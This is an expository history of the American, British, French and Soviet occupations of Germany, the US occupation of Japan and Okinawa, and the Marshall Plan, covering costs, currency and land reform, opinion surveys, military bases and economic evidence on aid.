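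The United States and Britain paid only part of the occupation's costs. German taxes covered the troops' housing and local services, and the occupiers exported German coal at well below the world price. They also took patents, industrial secrets and scientists. The historian John Gimbel thought that an estimate made at the time, which valued this knowledge at $10 billion, might not be far off, but nobody has a reliable way to value it.

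Still, the cost of relief gave legislators in Washington and London a reason to care whether Germany recovered, because American and British taxpayers had to buy food for German workers while their factories stood idle. The House of Commons had been able to ignore India at no cost to British voters because India paid for its own administration.

In February 1947 Truman sent Herbert Hoover to Germany. Hoover, a Republican and a former president, had organised food relief during and after the First World War. According to the Evening Star's *At Lowest Level* (1947), he recommended lending Germany 75 cargo ships and some fishing boats, and lifting the restrictions on its exports. He said delay only added to the burden on British and American taxpayers, and that nobody could call Germany an economic menace in its present state. In a March report he wrote that Germany could become a pastoral country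 only if the Allies killed or removed 25 million of its people. He also set up school meals that fed several million children.

### How policy changed

American policy had begun to shift before Hoover arrived. In May 1946 Clay stopped reparations shipments from the American zone because the four powers were not running Germany as a single economy. The farming east was sending little food to the industrial west, so the Americans were paying to bring food in while other occupiers took goods out. In September James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told an audience in Stuttgart that Germans should have their own government and that American troops would not leave before the other armies did. The United States and Britain merged the economies of their zones in January 1947, and at the end of that year the Americans took over most of Britain's costs there.

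In July 1947 Washington replaced JCS 1067 with a new directive, JCS 1779. USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) printed it for the staff and explained that it consolidated changes made over the previous two years. Washington now held that peace in Europe required "the economic contributions of a stable and productive Germany". Clay was to help Germans build a self-supporting state and encourage their self-government. The limits on industry were not to be permanent, and the army could no longer detain people without charge except for pressing security reasons. The United States also protected its taxpayers by refusing to pay for German reparations through higher spending on Germany.

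In August the Americans and British raised the industrial limits in their zones to roughly the output of 1936. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Clay and Lewis Douglas signed the plan in London. Douglas, who had resigned over JCS 1067, was now the American ambassador there. Dismantling continued with a shorter list of plants, and German workers were still protesting against it in 1950.

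Historians disagree about how much of the reversal was due to the Soviet Union. The usual account is that Washington rebuilt Germany as a barrier against communism. Gimbel argued that the army's concern about its costs came first, and that in 1945 and 1946 France did more than the Soviet Union to prevent joint administration by vetoing central German agencies. The timing supports his account for 1946, when Clay's main complaint was the cost of separate zones. After the foreign ministers failed to agree on Germany in Moscow in the spring of 1947, both motives favored rebuilding, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying for so long without the fear of communism.

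The Soviet delegate walked out of the joint Control Council in March 1948, and on 20 June the three western powers introduced a new currency, the Deutsche Mark. Edward Tenenbaum, an American in his twenties, directed much of the work. A group of German experts spent weeks in a guarded barracks drafting the regulations, but the Allies rejected most of their proposals. Everyone received 40 new marks at once and 20 more later. Wages and rents were converted one for one, while savings lost more than nine-tenths of their value. Owners of factories, houses and hoarded stock kept what they had.

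Goods appeared in shop windows almost overnight, partly because Ludwig Erhard, the German head of economic administration, lifted many price controls. Recorded industrial output in the American and British zones rose by about half between June and December. Abelshauser argued that recovery had started in 1947, and that some of the jump came from goods that firms had been hiding until money was worth having. Other economic historians give the reform more credit. In the American zone, nine in ten Germans called the reform necessary, though more than a third thought it treated small savers more harshly than the rich.

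The Soviet Union answered by blocking the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British supplied more than two million people there by air until the blockade ended in May 1949.

### The French and Soviet zones

Germany had occupied France until 1944 and taken enormous sums from it. French officials expected their zone to support the occupation and help rebuild France. They felled large areas of the Black Forest, removed machinery, bought most of the zone's exports at low prices, and kept more staff per head of population than the British or Americans did. They also attached the Saar, a coal district, to the French economy, where it remained until its voters rejected a separate status in 1955. Several hundred thousand German prisoners of war cleared mines, dug coal and worked on farms in France, the last of them until 1948. About 25,000 died in French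 captivity.

Older accounts describe the French zone as an exploited colony, and the comparison with French West Africa fits in one respect, since the governed paid for nearly everything. Later historians, including Rainer Hudemann, point out that French officials also reformed social insurance, spent heavily on schools and culture, and reopened the university at Mainz after almost 150 years. Both accounts can be true of the same officials. The French gave up their separate course in 1948 and 1949, when they needed American aid and joined their zone to the others.

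The Soviet Union took far more. The war had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the country's west, and Soviet crews began removing German factories almost as soon as the fighting stopped. By some estimates, they dismantled up to about 30 per cent of the Soviet zone's 1944 industrial capacity. They also tore up the second track on most railway lines. From 1946 Soviet managers ran some two hundred of the largest remaining firms and sent much of their output east. The Soviet Union officially recorded reparations of $4.3 billion, but Rainer Karlsch, a German economic historian, has estimated about $14 billion in 1938 prices by 1953. That is more than the $10 billion Stalin claimed from all of Germany at the Yalta conference. Soviet camps in the zone held more than 120,000 Germans, by Soviet figures, and about a third of them died.

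| | American zone | British zone | French zone | Soviet zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1946 | 17 million | 22 million | 6 million | 18 million |
| Ordinary ration in mid-1946, calories a day | 1,330 | 1,050 | 900 | 1,083 |
| Who paid for imported food | American taxpayers | British taxpayers, then mostly American ones | Mainly the zone itself | The zone itself, with few imports |
| What the occupier took | Some factories, patents, scientists | Factories, cheap coal, timber, patents | Timber, machinery, cheap exports, Saar coal | Much of the industry, then current output |
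| First state parliaments elected | Late 1946 | Mostly April 1947 | May 1947 | October 1946, with no more free elections until 1990 |

The ration figures, which German histories commonly quote, show what people were entitled to, but shops often had less. Rations also changed from month to month, so the ranking of the zones in mid-1946 did not hold throughout the occupation.

### Places the Western armies left

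The zones differed in too many ways for their later histories to show what effect the occupiers had. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (Martinez, Jessen and Xu, 2021) makes a closer comparison inside East Germany. When the war ended, American and British troops held almost 40 per cent of the area that the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had halted most of them at the rivers Elbe and Mulde because he expected too many casualties in taking Berlin. Truman withdrew them in early July in exchange for access to Berlin. By then, Western troops had occupied places west of the line for about 75 days on average. The paper compares these with places east of the line, which only the Red Army had occupied.

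In May 1953 the East German government demanded that workers produce over 10 per cent more for the same pay. In June strikes and protests spread across the country, many of them calling for free elections, until Soviet troops put them down. Martinez and colleagues had records of which municipalities with more than a thousand people saw a protest. Western districts were more industrial, so simply comparing the two sides of the line would mislead. The researchers therefore looked only at places within 50 kilometres of the line, and used each place's distance from it to estimate how the likelihood of protest changed from west to east. Gradual differences in industry or wealth would not cause a sudden jump at the line, so a jump would point to something that changed there.

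They found a step of 14 to 18 percentage points, depending on how they set up the calculation, in a sample where 22 per cent of places had a protest. To see whether chance could explain it, they repeated the calculation for 10,000 imaginary lines across East Germany. About 2 per cent of these lines produced an effect that large. The result also held where the real line did not follow a river.

Nothing that Western officials left behind clearly explains the difference. The Soviet authorities quickly replaced the mayors whom the Western armies had appointed. Migration, radio reception and the density of secret police informants did not explain it either. In a survey, former East Germans remembered the Western occupation as better run, and most of those in the affected area said that government got worse after the handover. They answered decades later, knowing how both Germanies had turned out.

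The study interprets this as evidence that a brief experience of better government made people more willing to resist a dictatorship. But people east of the line may have protested less because the Soviet arrival had frightened them more. The Red Army fought its way into the eastern places, and its soldiers committed rape on a vast scale, but it entered the western ones in peacetime and by agreement. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. In either case, the Western troops made their better impression in the spring and summer of 1945, while JCS 1067 was in force and the Americans were forbidding their soldiers to befriend Germans.

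### A voice before sovereignty

In October 1945 the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS) set up a unit to find out what Germans thought. It ran 72 major surveys in four years. Almost everyone had a ration card, so the interviewers could draw names from the card files. The unit also tested whether people told an occupying army the truth. In West Berlin in 1948 it sent out two teams to ask the same questions, one from the military government and one supposedly from a German institute. Answers differed significantly on a third of the questions, by 17 points at most. The head of the unit advised allowing a ten-point margin on sensitive subjects such as Nazism.

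Many of the survey results were unwelcome to officials. In late April 1946, after a cut in rations, 72 per cent of people in the American zone said they did not eat enough to work properly. The share who thought the Americans had helped reconstruction fell from 70 per cent in November 1945 to 44 per cent in September 1946. The share satisfied with the removal of Nazis fell from about half to a sixth by January 1949, mostly because people thought the tribunals punished minor party members more harshly than important ones. In August 1947, 55 per cent called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, and others may well have agreed but hidden it from the interviewers.

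It is less clear that this information changed policy. The reports reached the top of the military government, but officials were free to do nothing about the discontent they showed. Frederick Williams, who directed the unit, recalled that senior officials seldom asked it to study anything. Its own staff chose most of the topics, and by the end of 1947 they were also using the findings to suggest how to present American diplomacy to Germans.

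Elections gave Germans more influence. Clay held the first in January 1946, in small communities, although some of his advisers thought it was too soon. Former active Nazis could not vote. He wrote later that "never have I waited so anxiously to know how many voted". Of the turnout forecasts he received, the survey unit's was the closest. By the end of the year, voters in the American zone had elected county councils and state parliaments and approved state constitutions. The British and French followed within months. German ministers now answered to their own voters for schools, housing and food distribution, although they depended on the occupiers for much of the food.

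The occupiers could still overrule German voters. In December 1946, 72 per cent of voters in Hesse approved an article of their constitution that put mines, steel and railways into public ownership. Clay had insisted on a separate vote on the article, apparently hoping that it would fail, and he suspended much of it after it passed. JCS 1779 later stated that the United States did not want to impose its own form of society on Germans, but the army still blocked such plans.

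In July 1948 the three Western governors told the heads of the German states to call an assembly that would write a constitution. The Germans feared that this would make the division of their country permanent, so they insisted on calling the document a Basic Law and on having state parliaments, not voters, approve it. The Allies accepted the Basic Law with reservations, and it took effect in May 1949. In an OMGUS survey that year, only 39 per cent of people in the American zone knew that anyone had drafted a constitution.

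Merritt and Merritt concluded from such figures that the occupation had changed German political habits very little, and that the campaign against communism had displaced the effort to teach democracy. Their evidence stops in 1949, and later surveys found support for democracy growing through the 1950s and 1960s, as West Germans grew richer and got used to changing governments by voting. The occupation may have influenced West Germany more through the institutions it left than through any change in opinion by the time it ended.

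West Germans elected their first national parliament in August 1949, and Konrad Adenauer became chancellor by a single vote. Under an Occupation Statute that took effect in September, the three occupying powers kept control of foreign policy, foreign trade, disarmament and the Ruhr, and could veto German laws. They had set no date for giving up these powers, whereas the US Congress had set one for the Philippines. But after the Korean War began in 1950 they wanted German soldiers, and Adenauer demanded sovereignty in return. France's parliament delayed the bargain by rejecting a joint European army in 1954. Under a new agreement, West Germany became sovereign on 5 May 1955 and joined NATO, the Western military alliance, within days, though the three powers kept their rights over Berlin and a final peace settlement until 1991.

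## The American occupation of Japan and Okinawa

Japan regained its sovereignty on 28 April 1952, three years before West Germany. The peace treaty that ended the occupation left Okinawa, the largest of Japan's far southern islands, under the American military, which governed it for another twenty years. The same armed forces had defeated and occupied both places, so mainland Japan and Okinawa make a closer comparison than Germany and the Philippines.

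### Ruling through the old government

The Allies did not divide Japan into zones. Truman decided against it on 18 August 1945, three days after Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender, according to the National Diet Library in Tokyo. General Douglas MacArthur became Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), and the initials were also used for his headquarters. The MacArthur Memorial's *Occupation of Japan (1945-1952) Primary Resources* quotes his later claim to have had "absolute control over almost 80-million people". The other Allies had a commission in Washington and a council in Tokyo, but these seldom changed his decisions.

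MacArthur had few officers who could read Japanese. He first planned to govern the population directly, but on 3 September the foreign minister persuaded him to work through the existing cabinet, ministries and emperor. After that, SCAP usually sent instructions to the Japanese government, which turned them into laws. Yoshida Shigeru was prime minister for about two-thirds of the occupation, and Finn's *Winners in Peace* (1992) describes him as a filter through which American orders had to pass. Finn, who served in Tokyo as a young American diplomat, thinks Americans give the Japanese too little credit for the reforms. John Dower's *Embracing Defeat* (1999) is more critical of this arrangement, arguing that ruling through the ministries left Japan's bureaucrats even more powerful than during the war.

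In October 1945 SCAP ordered the Japanese government to release political prisoners and repeal the laws against dissent. The cabinet resigned instead of carrying out the order. The next cabinet had already agreed to give women the vote when MacArthur demanded it a few days later. Japanese suffragists had campaigned for it for more than twenty years. The new election law also lowered the voting age from 25 to 20, but it took the vote from Koreans and Taiwanese living in Japan, whom Japan had ruled as colonial subjects, and suspended elections in Okinawa.

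About two-thirds of eligible women voted in April 1946, and 39 women won seats, more than in any other lower-house election until 2005. But SCAP was barring some 200,000 people from public life for their part in the war, and it added Hatoyama Ichirō, whose party had won the most seats, to the list. Yoshida became prime minister instead.

MacArthur also took over the drafting of a constitution. In early February 1946, after a newspaper published a draft that left the emperor's powers largely intact, he told his own staff to write a better one. About two dozen Americans finished it in roughly a week. Their draft made the emperor a symbol without political power, renounced war and guaranteed equal rights for women. The Japanese government accepted it after MacArthur's aides told them that it was the emperor's best protection and that MacArthur might publish it himself if they refused.

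Japanese officials and members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, also made changes. Socialist members added a right to a minimum standard of living. Officials removed a clause that promised foreigners equal protection of the law, which would have helped the Koreans who had just lost the vote. The lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8, and it took effect in May 1947. According to Finn, most Americans in 1954 still expected a quick revision. The Japanese did not change a word of it in the following decades. This is good evidence that it suited many of them, although an amendment needed two-thirds of both houses and the left usually had enough seats to block one.

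A December 1945 law gave workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The University of Pittsburgh reports that unions had five million members by the end of 1946, about a third of workers outside agriculture.

### Taking land from landlords

About 47 per cent of Japan's people belonged to the farm population in April 1946, according to Grad's *Land Reform in Japan* (1948). About 70 per cent of farmers rented some or all of their land, and rents took between half and 70 per cent of the crop, according to Williamson's *Land Reform in Japan* (1951). Williamson had been deputy chief of SCAP's agriculture division.

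Reformers in the agriculture ministry had wanted to change this for years, but their first bill, in late 1945, let landlords keep more land than SCAP would accept. In 1946 William MacMahon Ball, an Australian who represented the British Commonwealth on the Allied Council in Tokyo, proposed that a landlord should keep only one cho (about a hectare) of rented land. He reasoned that the average farm was about that size, so the remaining tenants should be able to rent a farm that big. SCAP and the ministry agreed on a plan based on his proposal, and the Diet passed it that October.

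The government bought all the rented land of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep one cho of rented land on average, or four in the northern island of Hokkaido. Owners who farmed their own land could generally keep three cho, or twelve in Hokkaido, and more if the family could work it. In each of more than 11,000 villages and towns, an elected commission of five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers decided which fields to buy and who should get them. Most buyers kept farming the same fields and living in the same houses.

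The government set the price of land at forty times the official 1938 rent for rice paddies and forty-eight times for dry fields. This came to about 760 yen for a quarter of an acre of paddy, which Williamson thought close to the market price in 1946. The government then kept the price fixed through severe inflation, while the price it paid farmers for rice rose about eightfold in three years. By 1950 a paddy field cost a tenant about 5 per cent of one year's crop, according to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, calculates that a landlord who sold three cho of dry fields received less than a third of an industrial worker's pay for 1950. Officials refused to raise the price because landlords would have delayed their sales, hoping for another increase. Some landlords fell into poverty, and many sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the reform.

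| | Before the reform | In 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of farmland worked by tenants | 46% | 11% |
| Farmers who owned almost none of the land they worked | Nearly a third | 5% |
| Rent | 50–70% of the crop | In cash, at most 25% of the crop for paddies and 15% for dry fields |

By July 1950 the government had bought 4.76 million acres (about 1.9 million hectares) and resold nearly all of it. *Japan's post-war agrucultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries of Japan, gives a somewhat lower figure of 1.74 million hectares.

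Most of the economic evidence does not show that Japan's land reform raised output, although many development officials have cited it as proof that giving land to tenants does so. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, concludes that the reform had little effect on production. Small tenants became owners of the same small farms, and harvests recovered mainly because fertiliser supplies and technical knowledge did. Records of individual rice farms in 1947 and 1948 also show little effect on productivity. Ramseyer (2012), in *The Fable of Land Reform*, found that productivity grew most slowly in the areas where the most land changed hands. In the published version, Ramseyer (2015) argues that abolishing leases cut poor farmers off from capital, because a lease was a form of credit. A local landlord who knew a farmer well could in effect lend him a field, when a distant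 bank would not have lent to him. This argument leaves out who received the income. A tenant who had paid half his crop in rent was far better off as an owner, even if the field produced no more than before.

Kitamura looked for a slower effect. The new owners had a stronger incentive to invest, but small machines suited to Japanese fields became widely available only in the late 1950s. He compared municipalities with more and fewer owner-farmers before and after the machines arrived. In 1960 and 1965, a municipality where owners held ten percentage points more of the farmland had about one extra power tiller per hundred farm households. The average in 1965 was eight. It also had slightly fewer teenagers, since young people were leaving for the cities. The two groups followed similar paths before the machines came, which supports his reading, but wealthier villages might have bought machines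 sooner for other reasons.

The reform's effect on equality is clearer, though the occupation was only partly responsible for the fall in inequality. Moriguchi and Saez (2010) found that the richest Japanese people's share of income had already collapsed during the war, and argue that the reforms stopped it from recovering. The reform also had a political effect that Washington must have welcomed. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, found that it increased support for conservative parties and reduced support for socialists and communists, apparently because people who had just acquired land wanted stability.

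The United States had let landlords in the Philippines keep their land because it needed their cooperation. Japanese landlords belonged to a defeated enemy's ruling class and had no allies in Congress. Their weakness made it easy for a foreign general to carry out a land reform that helped millions of farmers.

### Hunger, censorship and the cost

The 1945 rice harvest was the worst in decades, and millions of soldiers and settlers were coming home from the lost empire. In the cities, the official ration in 1946 often provided little more than 1,000 calories a day, and people went to the countryside to trade kimonos for food. Congress paid for food aid mainly through GARIOA, the army relief budget that also covered Germany. American aid to Japan during the occupation totaled about $2 billion, though estimates differ by a few hundred million dollars depending on what they include. In 1962,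 Japan agreed to repay $490 million.

The Japanese paid to house and supply the occupation army. Dower estimates that this initially took about a third of the regular government budget, while many families were living in air-raid shelters or railway stations. By the checks in the first section, the arrangement was mixed, because American taxpayers paid for much of the imported food but Japanese taxpayers paid for officers' houses, trains and servants.

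The occupiers ordered the repeal of Japan's censorship laws and let the Japanese criticise their own government, but soon began censoring the country themselves. Newspapers, publishers and film companies could not criticise SCAP, mention that Americans had written the constitution or reveal that a censor had cut anything. Censors also held back much of the writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By Dower's count, they checked some 330 million letters and listened in on 800,000 telephone calls. Most of this censorship ended in 1949.

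Censors also suppressed reports of crimes by American soldiers, whom Japanese courts could not try. Soldiers committed robberies, assaults and rapes throughout the occupation, but nobody knows how many. Dower cites a calculation of 330 rapes and assaults on women a day for part of 1946. The historian Brian Walsh considers numbers of this size implausible, since police and army records show far fewer. Many victims would not have gone to the police, so those records surely undercount the crimes.

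The United States kept the emperor mainly for its own convenience. In a June 1945 poll, 77 per cent of Americans wanted him severely punished. MacArthur told Washington the following January that putting him on trial might require a million troops, and the prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial did not charge him. The American public also had little influence on other policy toward Japan, because it paid little attention. Finn credits Hirohito with making the surrender possible. Dower argues that protecting the man in whose name Japan had fought made it much harder for the Japanese to discuss their own responsibility for the war.

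Early in 1947, government workers' unions called a general strike for 1 February to demand higher pay and bring down Yoshida's government. MacArthur banned it the day before, saying that food and coal were too scarce for the country to stop its trains. The unions obeyed. In April the Socialists won the most seats in a general election and formed a coalition government. In 1948 MacArthur had the government take away public employees' right to strike.

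### The change of course

By 1948 the US government cared more about Japan's recovery than its reform. That January Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, called for a Japan that could support itself and deter any new totalitarian threat in Asia. In October the government adopted recovery as its main aim in Japan. It reduced reparations, and of the 325 companies that SCAP had considered breaking up, only 11 had to split. The people SCAP had barred from public life began to return, while companies and government offices dismissed more than 20,000 suspected communists and sympathisers. Japanese journalists later called this the "reverse course".

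To stop inflation, Washington sent Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker who had worked on currency plans for Germany. In 1949 he made the government run a budget surplus, ended most subsidies, stopped lending by a state bank that had been financing industry with new money, and fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar. Consumer prices had risen by 73 per cent in 1948, according to official figures that Kitamura cites. They rose by 25 per cent in 1949 and fell in 1950. Many small firms went bankrupt, and the national railways dismissed almost 100,000 workers. The Korean War then brought American military orders worth more than $2 billion, so it is hard to say whether Dodge's programme would have led to growth by itself.

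Historians have long argued about whose interests the change served. Dower presents it largely as the decision of American officials who were worried about the Soviet Union and China and found allies among Japan's conservatives. Others emphasise the cost to American taxpayers, or lobbying by American businessmen who disliked the attack on Japan's large companies. Finn accepts that the Cold War mattered but doubts that there was a single reversal. He points out that MacArthur thought the reforms were almost complete by 1948, that the Japanese were tired of them, and that they chose a conservative government. Miwa and Ramseyer reject the common view that the occupation caused Japan's boom, and give more weight to Japanese voters.

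Yoshida's party did win a majority in January 1949, but it had promised tax cuts and public works, and Dodge refused both. The general direction of Dodge's programme suited Japan's elected government, but an American had chosen it, and people who lost their jobs could not vote him out. He left most of the early reforms alone. Women kept the vote, farmers kept their land and workers in private firms kept their unions.

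### Okinawa under the generals

About 120,000 Okinawans, probably between a fifth and a quarter of the population, died in the battle for the island in the spring of 1945. American troops put the survivors in camps and built airfields on their farms. When people left the camps, many found runways or fences where their villages had been.

Under Article 3 of the 1951 peace treaty, the United States had full power to govern the islands until it asked the United Nations to make them a trust territory, which it never did. Japan kept what American officials called "residual sovereignty". Okinawans were neither American citizens nor nationals, so unlike Puerto Ricans, they could not gain a vote by moving to California. They had no seats in the Diet either. In 1947 an adviser to Hirohito had told the Americans that the emperor hoped they would stay in Okinawa for 25 to 50 years or longer, to protect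 Japan.

From 1952 Okinawans elected a legislature, but the Americans appointed the chief executive, and an American general could veto laws and dismiss officials. In December 1956 the voters of Naha, the capital, elected Senaga Kamejirō mayor. He was a left-wing opponent of the bases whom the Americans had imprisoned. The Americans cut off funds to the city, and when this failed to remove him they rewrote the election rules and barred him from office. They also built roads, brought malaria under control and helped to found the islands' first university, but no Okinawan vote could change what mattered most to the military.

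In the early 1950s the army offered landowners leases at very low rents, and most refused. In 1953 it gave itself the power to take their land without consent. In 1955 armed soldiers with bulldozers evicted farmers from the village of Isahama and the nearby island of Ie. Okinawan leaders went to Washington, and a congressional subcommittee came to investigate. Its 1956 report recommended paying for land in a single lump sum, which farmers saw as a forced sale. It also noted the advantages of a base where no foreign government could restrict nuclear weapons. Congress had finally looked into the dispute, but the result was closer to Mill's gloomy expectation than to what an advocate would want. Huge protests followed across the island. In 1958 and 1959 the army dropped the lump sums and raised rents several times over, but it kept the land.

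### Military value and the missing date

In July 1945 the Allies promised to leave mainland Japan once they had disarmed the country and the Japanese had freely chosen a peaceful government, though they set no date. In Okinawa, the United States stayed for its bases, and no reform could make those unnecessary. Eisenhower said in 1954 that the United States would keep its bases there "indefinitely".

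The Amami islands, just north of Okinawa, came under the same article of the treaty, and their people also campaigned to rejoin Japan. The United States had few military installations there and returned them in December 1953, less than two years after the treaty took effect. Protest and legal status were similar in the two places, so Okinawa probably stayed under American rule because of its greater military value.

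The good outcome on the mainland also depended partly on the bad one in Okinawa. MacArthur told the diplomat George Kennan in 1948 that with strong forces in Okinawa, the United States would not need permanent bases in the rest of Japan. Washington kept some there anyway, but when mainland protests grew in the 1950s, it withdrew most of its ground troops and moved Marines to Okinawa. According to Okinawa's prefectural government, the area of American bases fell by about three-quarters on the mainland between 1952 and 1960 and roughly doubled in Okinawa. Voters who disliked the bases could put pressure on mainland governments but not on the generals who ran Okinawa.

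Okinawans finally gained some influence through the Japanese government. A mass movement for return to Japan grew during the 1960s, as American bombers flew from the island to Vietnam. In 1968 the Americans allowed a direct election for chief executive, and Yara Chōbyō, a teachers' leader who demanded immediate return, won it. Japan could end its security treaty with the United States from 1970, and American officials feared they could lose all their bases in the country if they refused to give up Okinawa. In November 1969 Nixon agreed to return it. Finn, by then the State Department's director of Japanese affairs, coordinated the planning in Washington.

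The United States returned Okinawa to Japan on 15 May 1972 but kept most of its bases there. The islands have about 0.6 per cent of Japan's land and around 70 per cent of the area that American forces use exclusively. Okinawans have voted in Japanese elections since 1970, but they are only about 1 per cent of Japan's population. In a 2019 referendum, 72 per cent of those who voted opposed the landfill for a new Marine airfield at Henoko, but the national government continued the construction.

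## The Marshall Plan and American aid since

American generals could overrule voters in Naha and Hesse, but the United States did not govern France or Norway. Between 1948 and 1952 it helped pay for the recovery of sixteen European countries, nearly all of which had elected governments. Portugal was a dictatorship, and western Germany was under military government until 1949. Citizens of the recipient countries could not vote for the Congress that decided on the money, but their ministers could bargain with the Americans and had to defend the bargain at home.

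### How the plan worked

George Marshall, the Secretary of State, proposed the plan at Harvard on 5 June 1947, offering American help if the Europeans first agreed on a joint programme. The Soviet Union discussed the offer with Britain and France but refused to reveal its economic plans. It stayed out and kept its eastern European satellites out too. The sixteen countries that took part met in Paris in July and asked for $19 billion over four years. They received about $13.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *The Marshall Plan*. More than 90 per cent of the aid came as grants and the rest as cheap loans.

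Europe was short of dollars. In 1948 the participating countries' exports paid for only half their imports, and much of the wheat, fuel and machinery they needed came from the United States. Under the plan, a Dutch miller could order American wheat and pay for it in guilders. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the agency Congress set up to run the plan, paid the American seller in dollars. The guilders went into a "counterpart fund", which the Dutch government could spend only on projects the ECA approved, such as a power station.

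By the end of 1951 these funds held the equivalent of about $8.6 billion. Governments put more than half of it into investment, above all in electricity, railways and other utilities. Britain used its fund to pay off public debt, because spending the money would have pushed up prices.

The European governments helped to divide the aid. Each sent a yearly programme to the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which they ran jointly and which recommended shares to the ECA. They quarrelled a good deal because the total shrank every year, but they settled on a formula. Each government also promised the United States, in a signed agreement, to stabilise its currency, raise production and share economic information. American officials occasionally used the aid to enforce these promises. They threatened to cut off Italy's aid, and in April 1950 they withheld money from Greece. They had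 less influence over Britain, which had no projects for them to approve.

| Recipient | Aid, 1948–52 | Share of aid to individual countries | Aid per head, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.19 billion | 25% | $65 |
| France | $2.71 billion | 21% | $65 |
| Italy | $1.51 billion | 12% | $30 |
| West Germany | $1.39 billion | 11% | $30 |
| Netherlands | $1.08 billion | 8% | $105 |
| Greece | $0.71 billion | 5% | $95 |
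| Austria | $0.68 billion | 5% | $100 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | $0.56 billion | 4% | $65 |
| Seven others | $1.09 billion | 8% | $25 |

The plan cost a little over 1 per cent of American national income over its four years and was worth perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the recipients' income on average. The economic historian Alan Milward estimated that in the first year it was worth more than a tenth of national income in Austria and the Netherlands.

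### Winning over Congress

Truman was a Democrat who faced an election in 1948, and Republicans controlled Congress. The United States had already given Europe about $11 billion since mid-1945. Opponents called the Marshall Plan "money down a rat hole" and worked out that it would cost every American $129. In early autumn 1947 only half of Americans had heard of it, and many of those who had were against it.

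The administration sent cabinet members around the country to give speeches, while a committee of more than 300 prominent citizens lobbied Congress. More than 200 members of Congress travelled to Europe to see conditions there. By December two-thirds of Americans had heard of the plan and only 17 per cent opposed it. Officials described it as relief for the hungry, a way to prevent another war and a source of customers for American goods, but they found that fear of communism persuaded people best. In late February 1948, communists took over the government of Czechoslovakia. On 10 March the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, died in a fall from his window, and many suspected murder. The Senate passed the bill three days later by 69 votes to 17, and the House followed at the end of the month by 329 to 74.

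Business also had reasons to support the plan. The American Foreign Service Association's *Helping Europe Help Itself* describes a group of executives from large consumer-goods companies who wanted open markets abroad, but doubts that the plan was mainly for their benefit, since State Department diplomats favoured the same approach. Congress required half the goods to travel on American ships and a quarter of the wheat to arrive as flour, which gave work to American mills. Europeans spent about 70 per cent of the ECA's dollars in the United States. American farmers, who in the 1930s had wanted Philippine sugar and coconut oil kept out of their market, had surpluses to sell in 1948 and gained from feeding Europeans. But Congress rejected most of the amendments meant to help particular industries, and the ECA paid for European steel mills that would compete with American ones.

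Congress authorised the money for only a year at a time, so it had to renew the plan three times. Each renewal gave American voters another chance to object.

### What the aid achieved

By the end of 1951, industrial output in the participating countries was 35 per cent above its 1938 level and 55 per cent above its 1947 level. Their combined income rose by about a third during the plan. The Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) acknowledges that historians have largely stopped writing about the plan the way one American writer did, as the boldest and most successful foreign policy initiative ever attempted in peacetime.

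In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), Milward argued that Europe had not been close to collapse in 1947. Countries were running out of dollars because they were already recovering and buying machinery abroad. By his calculations, all of them except France and the Netherlands could have kept buying it without American aid if their people had eaten less imported food.

A rough calculation supports his doubts. If the aid added 2.5 per cent of national income to investment every year, and each four dollars of new capital produced one more dollar of output a year, the recipients' economies would have grown about 0.6 percentage points faster each year, less than a tenth of their growth in that period. De Long and Eichengreen (1991), in *The Marshall Plan*, also found that the aid was too small to speed up the recovery much by paying for investment or relieving shortages. They gave more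 weight to the conditions attached to it, which they think pushed governments to rely more on markets and less on controls. In a survey of this research, also called *The Marshall Plan*, Crafts (2011) concluded that the direct effects were positive but modest, and that the effects through policy may have been larger.

The argument about conditions is hard to test because every recipient accepted similar ones. West Germany lifted many price controls in June 1948, before much Marshall aid had reached it, while Britain kept some food rationing until 1954. Still, a government can remove controls more easily when there is food in the shops, and American wheat helped stock them.

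The best evidence that the plan had an effect comes from comparisons within Italy. In the 1950s an American programme that grew out of the plan took Italian managers to see how factories in the United States worked, and helped other firms buy American machines. A budget cut then confined the programme to a smaller area in each of five regions. The economist Michela Giorcelli compared firms that took part with similar firms that lost eligibility in the cut. Those that had sent managers were more likely to survive, and their lead in sales was still growing fifteen years later. Firms that received only machines gained less, and for a shorter time. Technical help of this kind made up less than half of 1 per cent of all Marshall aid.

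Nicola Bianchi and Giorcelli compared Italian provinces that received different amounts of money to rebuild infrastructure. Farm output rose faster in provinces with larger grants, especially for perishable crops that had to reach market quickly. Farmers there also bought more machinery, and industry hired more workers. Badly bombed provinces may have had more room to recover even without the grants. Some of one province's gains may also have come at the expense of another, so the results cannot show how much the grants raised growth in Italy as a whole.

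The political effects are just as hard to isolate. By one estimate, communist strength in western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951. But the journalist Theodore White, writing in 1953, thought recovery had done little to weaken communist loyalty among poor workers, because the money had reached factory owners first.

### Aid to countries with colonies

Nearly three-fifths of Marshall aid went to Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal, which together held most of the world's remaining colonies. Some Americans objected that the money would help these countries keep their colonies. Even if the Dutch government spent all its aid on wheat, the aid left it more of its own money to spend on fighting in Java.

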